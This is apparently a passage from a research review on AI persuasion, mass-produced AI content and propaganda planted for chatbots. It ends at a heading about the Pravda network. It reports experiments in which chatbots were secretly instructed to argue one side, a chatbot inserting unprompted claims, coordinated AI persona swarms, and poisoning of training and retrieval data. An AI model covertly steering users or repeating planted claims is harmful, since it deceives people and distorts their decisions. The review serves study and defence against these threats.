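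In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, truth helped human persuaders more than it helped the AI. Humans won people over 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33% of the time when they argued for a false one. The AI's rates were 78% and 63%. The difference in how much truth helped could be due to chance, but it suggests that truth may matter less when the persuader is better at arguing. Human persuaders did worst (26%) when they argued for a false answer that they believed was false, and best (74%) when they argued for a true answer that they had at first got wrong.

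The AI advisors were less persuasive with falsehoods partly because, once again, they sometimes gave up arguing for them. Across the four experiments, they abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one in only one of 1,467 conversations. Without the conversations where the AI gave up, the overall advantage for truth was small enough that it could be chance, though the link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. If newer models follow instructions more faithfully, this accidental protection will shrink.

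Informing people also requires evidence, which can be scarce just after an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within 11 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and within eight days of the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with a control group, roughly half the usual effect for long-established theories. A plain list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point. So little was known about Trump's attacker that the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to jump to conclusions.

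The researchers did not test an AI that promoted these new theories, but one that could invent evidence would not have had to wait for investigators to find any. Truth probably has the smallest advantage in the first days after an event, when propagandists using the firehose of falsehood try to get their version out first.

Relying on AI can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI while solving reasoning problems. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people without AI, yet consulting the AI raised their confidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received mostly wrong advice stopped saying they did not know and answered anyway, more confidently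 and more often incorrectly.

That confidence may not be permanent. In Jones and colleagues' pooled results, people who were 90% sure of a wrong answer still switched about 77% of the time when an AI argued for the right one. However, people who already feel sure have little reason to ask again.

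## How large the effect is in ordinary use

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In everyday life, people would have to start that conversation themselves, stay in it, and act on it afterwards. Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it persuades each of them, and that most studies measure only persuasiveness. A chatbot that moves people 12 points but reaches one person in a hundred changes average opinion by about a tenth of a point.

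### Whether people start these conversations

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in two survey experiments that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos from human advocates and campaigns. They then tried to recruit people for persuasive conversations by placing an advert on Meta's social networks that offered $1 for talking to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote a second. The researchers assume that each of the 73 longer conversations would raise support for a policy by 5 percentage points over the long term, which averages about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advert.

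Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts, which do not need a reply from the viewer. But this comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that, outside the survey, a chatbot keeps all of its effect while a video keeps only 1%, the lowest estimate from 12 experts. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7.

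A company that already runs a popular chatbot can reach users without advertising, but it still needs them to bring up the right subject. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used AI models to classify 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, from three public collections. Only 3.9% touched on politics, even under a definition broad enough to include questions about government forms and benefits. About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or argued. In the largest collection, about one conversation in 600 concerned elections or voting. These collections do not represent all users, because they contain only conversations that people agreed to release or chose to share.

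The same data suggest that people will continue a political conversation at length once they have a reason to start one. In the largest collection, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. However, Zu thinks these longer conversations often involve practical work, such as revising an appeal or understanding an official notice, where a chatbot has less opportunity to argue for a policy than in a debate.

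### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The most direct test of persuasion in ordinary use is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups.

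For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and one of them, with 632 people, also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Participants could talk about anything, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

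The secret instruction allowed the chatbot to mention basic income only when the conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so once per conversation, in one or two sentences. The researchers chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it and partly because it is easy to bring up. Everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

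Even so, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, and basic income had come up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Some of these mentions were too balanced to count as persuasion, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued for its assigned side.

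The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, and in more familiar units. The figures on the 0–100 scale are converted from the researchers' five-point scale.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
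| Effect on a 0–100 scale | about 1 point | about 12 points |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The single open conversation was about as persuasive as the conversations in earlier experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The effect of the hidden argument was hard to distinguish from zero, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the one-point change in support could easily be chance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

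### Why passing mentions did so little

Part of the gap arose because many participants never saw the argument. After adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who saw the argument because of the secret instruction, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the hidden group might have read about basic income weeks before the final survey. The hidden argument seemed to work better on people who had discussed a related subject in the last 24 hours (0.099 standard deviations) than on those who had done so in the last week (0.059). People were not randomly assigned to these groups, but we would expect this pattern if the effect faded quickly.

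People in the hidden group also read much less about basic income. The sentences that named it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw the chatbot argue its side did so in about 2.7 conversations on average, so they read roughly 150 words on the subject in eight weeks, scattered among answers about other things. People in the open conversation read more than that in a few minutes, and could raise objections and get replies.

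The experiment therefore provides good evidence about hidden persuasion through passing mentions, but little about a chatbot that hides its aim and also fills a conversation with claims. A pilot study on the same platform came closer to testing this. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to use the strongest evidence that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. For the other group, it gave a balanced account.

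The one-sided version moved people 0.17 standard deviations further towards its position than the balanced one, about five times the effect of the hidden argument about basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the final survey. The pilot was not registered in advance, and it used a different subject, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a chatbot can hide its aim and still persuade people, provided they are discussing the subject, which the researchers paid participants to do in the pilot.

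### Whether volume and concealment work against each other

A chatbot that argues more might persuade more but also be easier to detect. People in the hidden group, whose chatbot made only passing mentions, were slightly more likely than those who used the ordinary chatbot to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. The open conversation aroused far more suspicion, with differences of 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations on the same two questions.

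People may also like an answer less when it is more openly persuasive. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to slip in a mention of basic income, and generated a new reply to each using the openly persuasive instructions. A reward model scored the original reply higher in 67% of cases, and in 80% of cases where the new reply also mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company may struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions.

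However, none of those users had asked about basic income, and making many claims seems to make manipulation easier to notice mainly when the chatbot has to change the subject. Someone who wants help with a household budget will probably notice a long argument about welfare policy. But someone who asks whether basic income works expects a long answer full of facts, so a large number of claims would not look suspicious, and the user might have no way of knowing that the chatbot had left out the other side.

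Ordinary chatbot answers already look a lot like persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated 6,000 conversations that began with real requests for information or advice on Reddit. When the models had no instruction to persuade, another AI model found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of the human comments on the same requests. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies without an instruction to persuade and 77.4% with one, so a user could hardly recognise a persuasive chatbot from its use of logical arguments alone.

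The audit does not show that chatbots change people's minds in nearly every conversation. Its list of 40 techniques includes encouraging people and inviting them to reflect, so most helpful answers would contain at least one. The users were also simulated, so nobody's opinions could change. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a message does not mean the message is persuasive.

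Suspicion is also only a partial defence. People in the open conversation clearly noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but their views still moved 12 points. If people notice a company's chatbot manipulating them, the greater risk to the company may be that users leave or outsiders investigate, rather than that the persuasion fails. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets quickly reported it.

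### Whether changed opinions lead to action

A persuasive conversation matters less if people do nothing afterwards. In the petition experiments mentioned earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues measured action directly with 14,779 people. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, and the conversations averaged about seven minutes. People who signed also had to agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

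The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with non-political conversations. In the first, participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus they had earned. Chatbots can therefore get people to act, at least when the action is easy and people can take it immediately.

The information prompt changed attitudes more than other prompts did, but it did not gain more signatures. The researchers looked for the same pattern in how much people said they had learned. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, support for the petition rose more where people reported learning more (*r* = 0.87), but the number of signatures did not (*r* = −0.15). The second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies, gave almost the same correlations.

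The finding that information drives attitudes but not behaviour is less certain than it sounds. Fifteen combinations and eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link between learning and signing. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which leaves little variation for any measure to explain. The information prompt still gained many signatures, so a conversation full of facts can lead people to act, even if the facts are not the reason.

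These results weaken the argument that volume lets AI mislead people at scale, because a large number of claims may change what people think about an issue more than what they do. But most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters, so a misleading chatbot could mobilise people without changing any opinions. Experiments that measure only attitudes would not detect this risk.

### When a small effect could still matter

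The second *International AI Safety Report* finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective in the real world. It suggests that experiments might overstate the danger because they leave out the cost of distribution, and because people outside the laboratory have more to lose by being wrong and may hear competing views. The small effect in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this caution, but they point out that even an effect of that size could matter in a close election.

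Suppose one voter in five used a chatbot with a hidden political instruction, and it raised support for a ballot proposal among those voters by one percentage point. Support among all voters would rise by 0.2 points. With five million voters, that is 10,000 people, and the margin would change by 20,000 votes if all of them would otherwise have voted against. This could decide a very close contest. But the one-point estimate is highly uncertain, and the researchers studied a subject on which they expected opinions to move easily. They would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, where more people have already made up their minds.

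Small effects might also add up through repetition, though there was no sign of this in the field experiment. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most chances to bring up basic income later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Even the first group averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so dozens of them over several years could still have an effect. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, whereas people may be less guarded with an assistant they have relied on for years.

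A chatbot has a much better opportunity to manipulate people when they ask it how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October that some Americans were doing this before the midterm elections. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites a newspaper report that voters were photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them in. These voters start the conversation themselves, want a detailed answer and may act on it the same day. If they ask about an obscure local measure, they may also know too little to notice what the answer leaves out.

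Direct requests for voting advice still seem to be rare. In Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation. Free Systems also found that Americans get information from Claude rather than recommendations, and that they seek more of it near elections. But a chatbot can mislead people who only ask for information by selecting which facts to give them, so the share of conversations about elections may be a better guide to the risk than the share asking for recommendations. Even a small share can amount to many messages. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Zu, people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, and one in a thousand of those would be 18 million.

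To measure the effect in ordinary use, researchers would need to study people who raise a political subject themselves. Participants would first consent to being misled at some point. A chatbot could then give some of them a balanced answer and others a one-sided one. The researchers could independently vary how many claims the chatbot made and whether it declared its aim, and follow participants until after they had acted. For ethical reasons, the study would probably have to involve a less consequential decision than a vote in a real election.

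Such an experiment would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in support, if its design were similar to the field experiment's. The field experiment had 2,566 people, and its estimate of a one-point change had a standard error of 1.36 points. Few universities could recruit 37,000 people, but the companies that run popular chatbots have enough users. These companies could also publish how often people ask about a particular contest, how long those conversations last, and how many claims people receive in reply. These figures would show how often the conditions of the laboratory experiments occur in ordinary use.

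## How cheap content crowds out what people need to read

Mass-produced, low-quality content, often called AI slop, can do harm without holding anyone's attention or persuading them, because it takes the place of something more useful. Someone who looks up a medicine and finds ten padded articles may give up before reaching the safety warning.

### A simple model of crowding out

Suppose a feed draws on a pool of *s* sound items and *j* junk items, and a reader looks at *k* of them at random. On average the reader sees this many sound items:

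*k* × *s* / (*s* + *j*)

A reader who has time for ten items, and picks them at random from 100 sound items and 100 junk items, will see five sound ones on average. If the junk grows to 900 items, the average falls to one. All 100 sound items are still available and as convincing as before, but the chance of seeing a particular one, such as a product recall, has fallen from 5% to 1%.

A filter that removes 90% of the junk leaves 90 of the 900 junk items, which brings the average back up to 5.3 sound items in ten. But whoever makes the junk can cancel this out by posting ten times as much. Of 9,000 junk items, 900 get past the filter, and the reader is back to one sound item in ten. Producing that much was expensive when a person had to write each item, but it costs very little now. Filters can also remove sound items by mistake. If one removed half the sound items along with 90% of the original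 900 junk items, the reader would average only 3.6 sound items in ten.

Real feeds and search engines rank items instead of showing them at random. If the ranking makes each sound item *w* times as likely to appear as each junk item, the average becomes roughly *k* × *ws* / (*ws* + *j*). With 900 junk items, a *w* of 9 restores the average to five, and a *w* of 100 raises it to 9.2. If the ranking instead favours junk, so that each sound item is only half as likely to appear as each junk item, the reader sees about one sound item for every 18 junk items. Ranking can therefore protect readers from a great deal of junk, provided it can still distinguish sound items from junk.

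In the model, every item is either sound or junk, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People wrote plenty of junk before 2022, and a good article written with AI counts as sound. Most measurements count all AI text, whatever its quality, so they give only an upper limit on the amount of AI-written junk.

### How much text AI now writes

Several groups have measured AI text on the web by running samples of pages through detectors, programs that estimate whether a text came from a language model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues,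 2026) looked only at newly published websites. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the search-marketing firm Graphite's count of new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites that AI had mostly written.

For email, the computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, cites a Columbia University study of spam.

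| Material | Share written or edited by AI | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues: 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, two detectors, corrected for their errors |
| English web pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues: 10,000 pages, one detector, no correction |
| English web pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third | The same sample, without older pages |
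| New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues: monthly samples from the Internet Archive, one detector |
| New English-language articles, since early 2025 | About half | Graphite, reported by Axios: 55,400 pages from 2020 to 2026, three detectors |
| Sites with mostly AI text, early 2026 | 20.9% | He and Govindan: 15 pages per site, one detector |
| Spam emails, April 2025 | 51% | Columbia University, cited by Narayanan |

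The figures differ partly because some count only new material, while others include everything still online from before ChatGPT. That does not explain every difference. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI text, three times the Pew figure, although both groups used the same main detector. They estimate that the detector misses about a quarter of fully AI-written English text, but correcting for this would raise Pew's 10% only to about 14%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what each group counted, such as whether they included lightly edited pages. The exact share of pages with AI text is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly rising. Visokay and colleagues found that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

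The spam figure shows that senders have switched to AI, but it doesn't show whether people receive more spam than before.

AI text is also most common on the sites people are least likely to see. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score based on how often someone clicking links at random would land on each one. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The share was about 6% on US government and university domains. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that someone clicking at random would find AI text on somewhere between 16% and 21% of the pages they landed on, compared with 24% of all pages. Real readers don't click at random, so this is only a guide.

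The share of AI-written text also varies across social media. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), researchers ran detectors on posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit and got almost the same results for 2024–25 as for 2021–22. But the main detector could not reliably recognise AI comments, so it may have missed some.

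### Whether the AI text is junk

Dolezal and colleagues compared the months in their sample and found no sign that false statements were more common when more of the new websites used AI. Yet three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed said they were encountering incorrect information more often as AI content spread.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the accuracy check covered only about 250 sites and could catch only claims that someone can clearly refute. Vague or suggestive statements would have passed the check.

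Dolezal and colleagues did find that average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among AI-written sites than among other sites, though low in both groups. The model doesn't include this form of crowding out. It counts ten articles with the same accurate advice as ten sound items, even though a reader who opens all ten learns little more than from the first.

### How well ranking holds it back

According to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, AI generated only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search, but about half of new articles. This gap overstates how strongly Google's ranking favours human writing, because search results also include older articles, many from before ChatGPT.

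Results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, are similar. The researchers He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches in 2025 and found at least one site with mostly AI text in the top ten results for 43.8% of them. But only about one in seven of the results they could classify led to such a site, so a typical reader would still see eight or nine others in the first ten. Within the top 20, Bing placed the AI sites barely lower than the rest (a median rank of 12 compared with 11). Bing may still have kept many other AI sites out of the top 20, but this comparison doesn't cover those.

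A study by He and Govindan found 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, with more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author. Producing that many posts makes sense if a few rank well for searches that nobody else has written about. Readers with unusual questions are probably the least protected, because search engines have few reliable pages to rank above these posts.

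Social media feeds rank posts partly by engagement, meaning the reactions and comments they receive, and this may favour AI text. Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for AI use on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each author's posts with one another. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more engagement, which compounds to a small advantage of about 16% over the full scale. Most of this advantage was associated with AI-assisted posts being longer and containing fewer links.

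How often people post may matter more. The researchers also split each author's posting history in half. Authors who used more AI in the second half posted 10.7% more often than in the first, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often. AI may not have caused the increase, since people may have turned to it because they wanted to post more, but either way the heavier users took up more of the feed.

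### What fact-checkers have found about harm

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in *What's the harm?* that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked. To find out how much of such material matters, Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. The items included videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots, and together had tens of millions of views.

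In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact judged that 94 of the 112 items gave a substantially false or misleading impression. Only 46 of the 112 had real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to someone's health. The harm ratings are judgements about what could happen, made with a risk model, and the items were not a representative sample. Still, they show that content can be misleading but have little potential for harm, so counting fakes is a poor measure of the danger.

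Fact-checkers also have more to read than they have time for, so checking an AI fake, even one that does no direct harm, leaves less time for other claims. According to an earlier Full Fact report, described in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), people mislead others more often by misusing genuine information than by fabricating it. If striking AI fakes take checkers' time away from misused genuine information, the public could be less well protected against the more common problem.

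### When effort stops being a signal

People with too much to read often look for signs of effort. To sort 50 applications quickly, an employer might first read those that respond to the details of the job, because tailoring an application takes time and suggests that the applicant is serious. AI can now produce the same signs of effort in seconds, so people have more to read and lose one way of sorting it.

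*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured this loss on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a cover letter for any job advert. Employers could not see who had used it. The researchers analysed more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs, and measured how closely each letter was tailored to its advert by comparing the keywords in both.

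Before the tool launched, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters were closely tailored. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 52%. The tool had written only 16.8% of the letters, but the correlation also fell for letters written without it. Employers could not tell which applicants had tailored their letters themselves, so those applicants benefited less from doing so. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. General-purpose chatbots were improving at the time and may also have contributed.

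Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs on the site, and the correlation between these scores and being contacted rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall amount of hiring or in wages. Capable newcomers probably lose out, because they have no record and can no longer stand out by writing a careful letter.

The same may happen wherever readers respond to a flood of poor content by trusting only names they know. A search engine that favours established sites keeps out a lot of junk, along with good new sites. In the model, readers can find sound items again, but some writers of sound items lose their readers.

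### Institutions that have to read what they receive

A social media user can scroll past junk, but some institutions must look at everything people send them, because the law requires it or because one message in a hundred may be vital. Narayanan lists 50 kinds of message that now take almost no effort to produce, including job applications, letters to politicians, insurance claims and freedom of information requests. The three institutions below show what can happen when such messages arrive in large numbers.

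The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports looked like AI slop and that only about one in 20 had identified a real flaw. Three or four people typically examined each report. If each spent an hour on it, the team would have worked 60 to 80 hours for every real flaw. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg had also praised a researcher whose AI tools found dozens of genuine bugs. As models improve, maintainers may receive more valid reports than they have time to address.

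In October 2025 arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month and said most were little more than annotated bibliographies. AI had made such papers quick to write, but experts still had to spend time finding the valuable ones.

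**Public comments.** In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some websites. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them supporting repeal, and one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators identified many of the fakes partly because they shared the same wording, but a language model could now word each comment differently.

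### Deliberate floods and accidental ones

The fake comments came from people who set out to distort a consultation, but the bug reports and review articles mostly came from people who wanted something ordinary, such as a reward or a longer list of publications. They didn't need to overwhelm readers, and most would have preferred readers with more time. Most AI text on the web seems to be published for similarly ordinary reasons. Dolezal and colleagues attribute it largely to economic incentives rather than coordination. He and Govindan found that 79.6% of sites with mostly AI text had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of other sites.

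An accidental flood of content can bury a safety warning just as well as a deliberate one, even though it manipulates nobody by most of the definitions discussed earlier. It can also be harder to stop. Investigators may be able to trace a deliberate campaign to its operator and end it by removing them, but they can't do this when a million people each send one more application. Each of those people may also be acting sensibly, since an applicant who holds back while everyone else sends more will fall behind.

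Deliberate floods can have more effect with fewer items, because the operator chooses when to post them. Suppose a feed carries 100 sound and 100 junk items every day, and someone adds 800 junk items on the day of a riot. This increases the year's total by only about 1%, so it would be hard to see in an annual average. But on that day, a reader who looks at ten items sees, on average, one sound item instead of five. The Chinese officials whose posts King and colleagues studied seem to have done this, posting in bursts around moments of unrest.

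### Coordinated AI personas

An operator can also use volume to make an opinion look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI could make this far more effective. The authors, who include computer scientists, psychologists and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, published the paper in *Science* in 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that:

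- keep lasting identities and remember what they have done;
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt as people and platforms respond;
- need very little human supervision;
- can operate on several platforms at once.

Schroeder and colleagues expect that one operator could run a swarm of thousands of fake accounts. Each account could have its own style and posting habits and spend months joining in with a community, whereas older fake accounts repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule.

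The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable only if those others reached it independently. If 100 people comment on a local plan and 30 support it, an operator who adds 100 supportive accounts makes support appear to rise from 30% to 65%. A reader who looks at ten random comments will still see three or four from opponents, but will probably conclude that most people are in favour.

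Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, and that people could stop believing anyone online is real. In response, platforms might give more prominence to celebrities and verified accounts, making ordinary users less visible, much as newcomers on Freelancer.com lost out to workers with a track record.

These are mostly predictions. The paper describes the harms as conditional on how platforms rank posts and make money. Platforms also have a reason to act, since they lose revenue if users leave. The paper shows that each component of a swarm exists or is close to existing, but it does not document a working swarm that changed what a population believes.

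### The case that the fears are overblown

In the best-known reply, *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that a larger supply of misinformation would make little difference, because the internet already held far more than anyone could read. Demand limits its influence. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets and see little misinformation, while the minority who seek it out already have plenty. They also doubted that better quality or personalisation would make misinformation much more effective, since crude fakes already work on people who want to believe them, and a tailored message still has to reach its target.

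In the model's terms, they expect *w* to be very high for most people. If a reader goes straight to a trusted news site, it hardly matters whether the rest of the web contains 900 junk items or 9 million.

Evidence from before generative AI supports doubts about how much fake accounts influence people. During the 2016 US election campaign, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of this content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But they argue that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that it depended on human staff, who are slower and more expensive than AI.

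Recent elections have not shown the effects that many people feared. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, studied the 2024 elections, in which more than 2 billion people could vote. It found no conclusive evidence that AI content had directly changed a major result, but did see a growing risk to public trust, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 review by Simon and Altay, concluded that AI's effect on elections had so far been limited, largely because changing people's votes is difficult by any method. Catherine Connolly won Ireland's 2025 presidential election even though a fake video claimed three days before the vote that she had withdrawn, as reported in Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'*.

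This evidence does not rule out an effect from AI content. A shift of half a percentage point would rarely change a result, and researchers would struggle to separate it from the effects of everything else in a campaign. Connolly's victory shows only that the video did not make her lose the election. The 2024 elections also took place before AI agents could easily run accounts for months with little supervision, so they did not test the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

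The argument from demand is persuasive for national news, where most readers have a trusted source and know where to find it. It is weaker for an obscure how-to question or a local plan, where readers may have no familiar outlet and must rely on whatever a search or a comment section offers. It is weakest for the curl volunteers or an agency running a consultation, because they cannot read only the senders they already trust, and their workload grows with the number of messages they receive. That harm is already well documented, but there is still little evidence that floods of AI content change the views of whole electorates.

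## How planted content reaches people through AI answers

Planting content means publishing pages for AI systems to learn from or retrieve, a practice researchers also call LLM (large language model) grooming. People who ask a chatbot leave most of the choice of sources to the software, so planted content can reach them even if nobody visits the pages themselves. This weakens the argument that demand limits misinformation, because that argument assumes readers choose their own sources.

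### Two routes into an answer

One route is through training data. Programs called crawlers copy pages from across the web, and a developer filters out duplicates, spam and unwanted sites before training a model on the rest. A claim that appears in many of the remaining documents can influence answers for as long as people use the model, which usually can't show where the claim came from. But a propagandist has to wait for the next model, and can't easily tell whether any of their pages got through the filter.

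The other route is retrieval. A chatbot with web access turns the user's question into one or more searches, reads some of the results, and writes an answer from them, often with links. A planted page can affect answers within hours of going online, but only when a search returns it. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, blames retrieval for a rise in chatbot errors, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. Chatbots used to decline some questions about the news, but now answer them from live search results that propagandists can fill.

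### Data voids

A data void is a question on which few reliable pages exist. Suppose someone plants 20 pages claiming that France has banned a common painkiller, and another 20 claiming that the mayor of a small town has secretly sold its reservoir. There are 5,000 reliable pages about the painkiller but only one about the reservoir, a notice from the town council. A chatbot that read ten random pages about the painkiller for each answer would find a planted page about once in 25 answers. If it read ten pages about the reservoir, at least nine would be planted.

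Better ranking could put the council's notice first, but it couldn't add a second reliable page. The chatbot might still base its answer on the notice rather than the other nine pages, or reply that it had found too little information to answer. In a data void, the answer therefore depends heavily on how the model evaluates its sources.

False claims often start out in a data void, with no reliable coverage to contradict them, because journalists rarely report that something did not happen. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media said Russia had captured. No mainstream outlet had covered the capture, which GDI says never happened. When the researchers asked Mistral Large, a French model, whether Russia had taken the village, the answer was yes.

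Some voids last only until reporters cover the story. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A void can also exist for a chatbot on a question that newspaper subscribers can read about. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, notes that leading newspapers usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

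### The Pravda network

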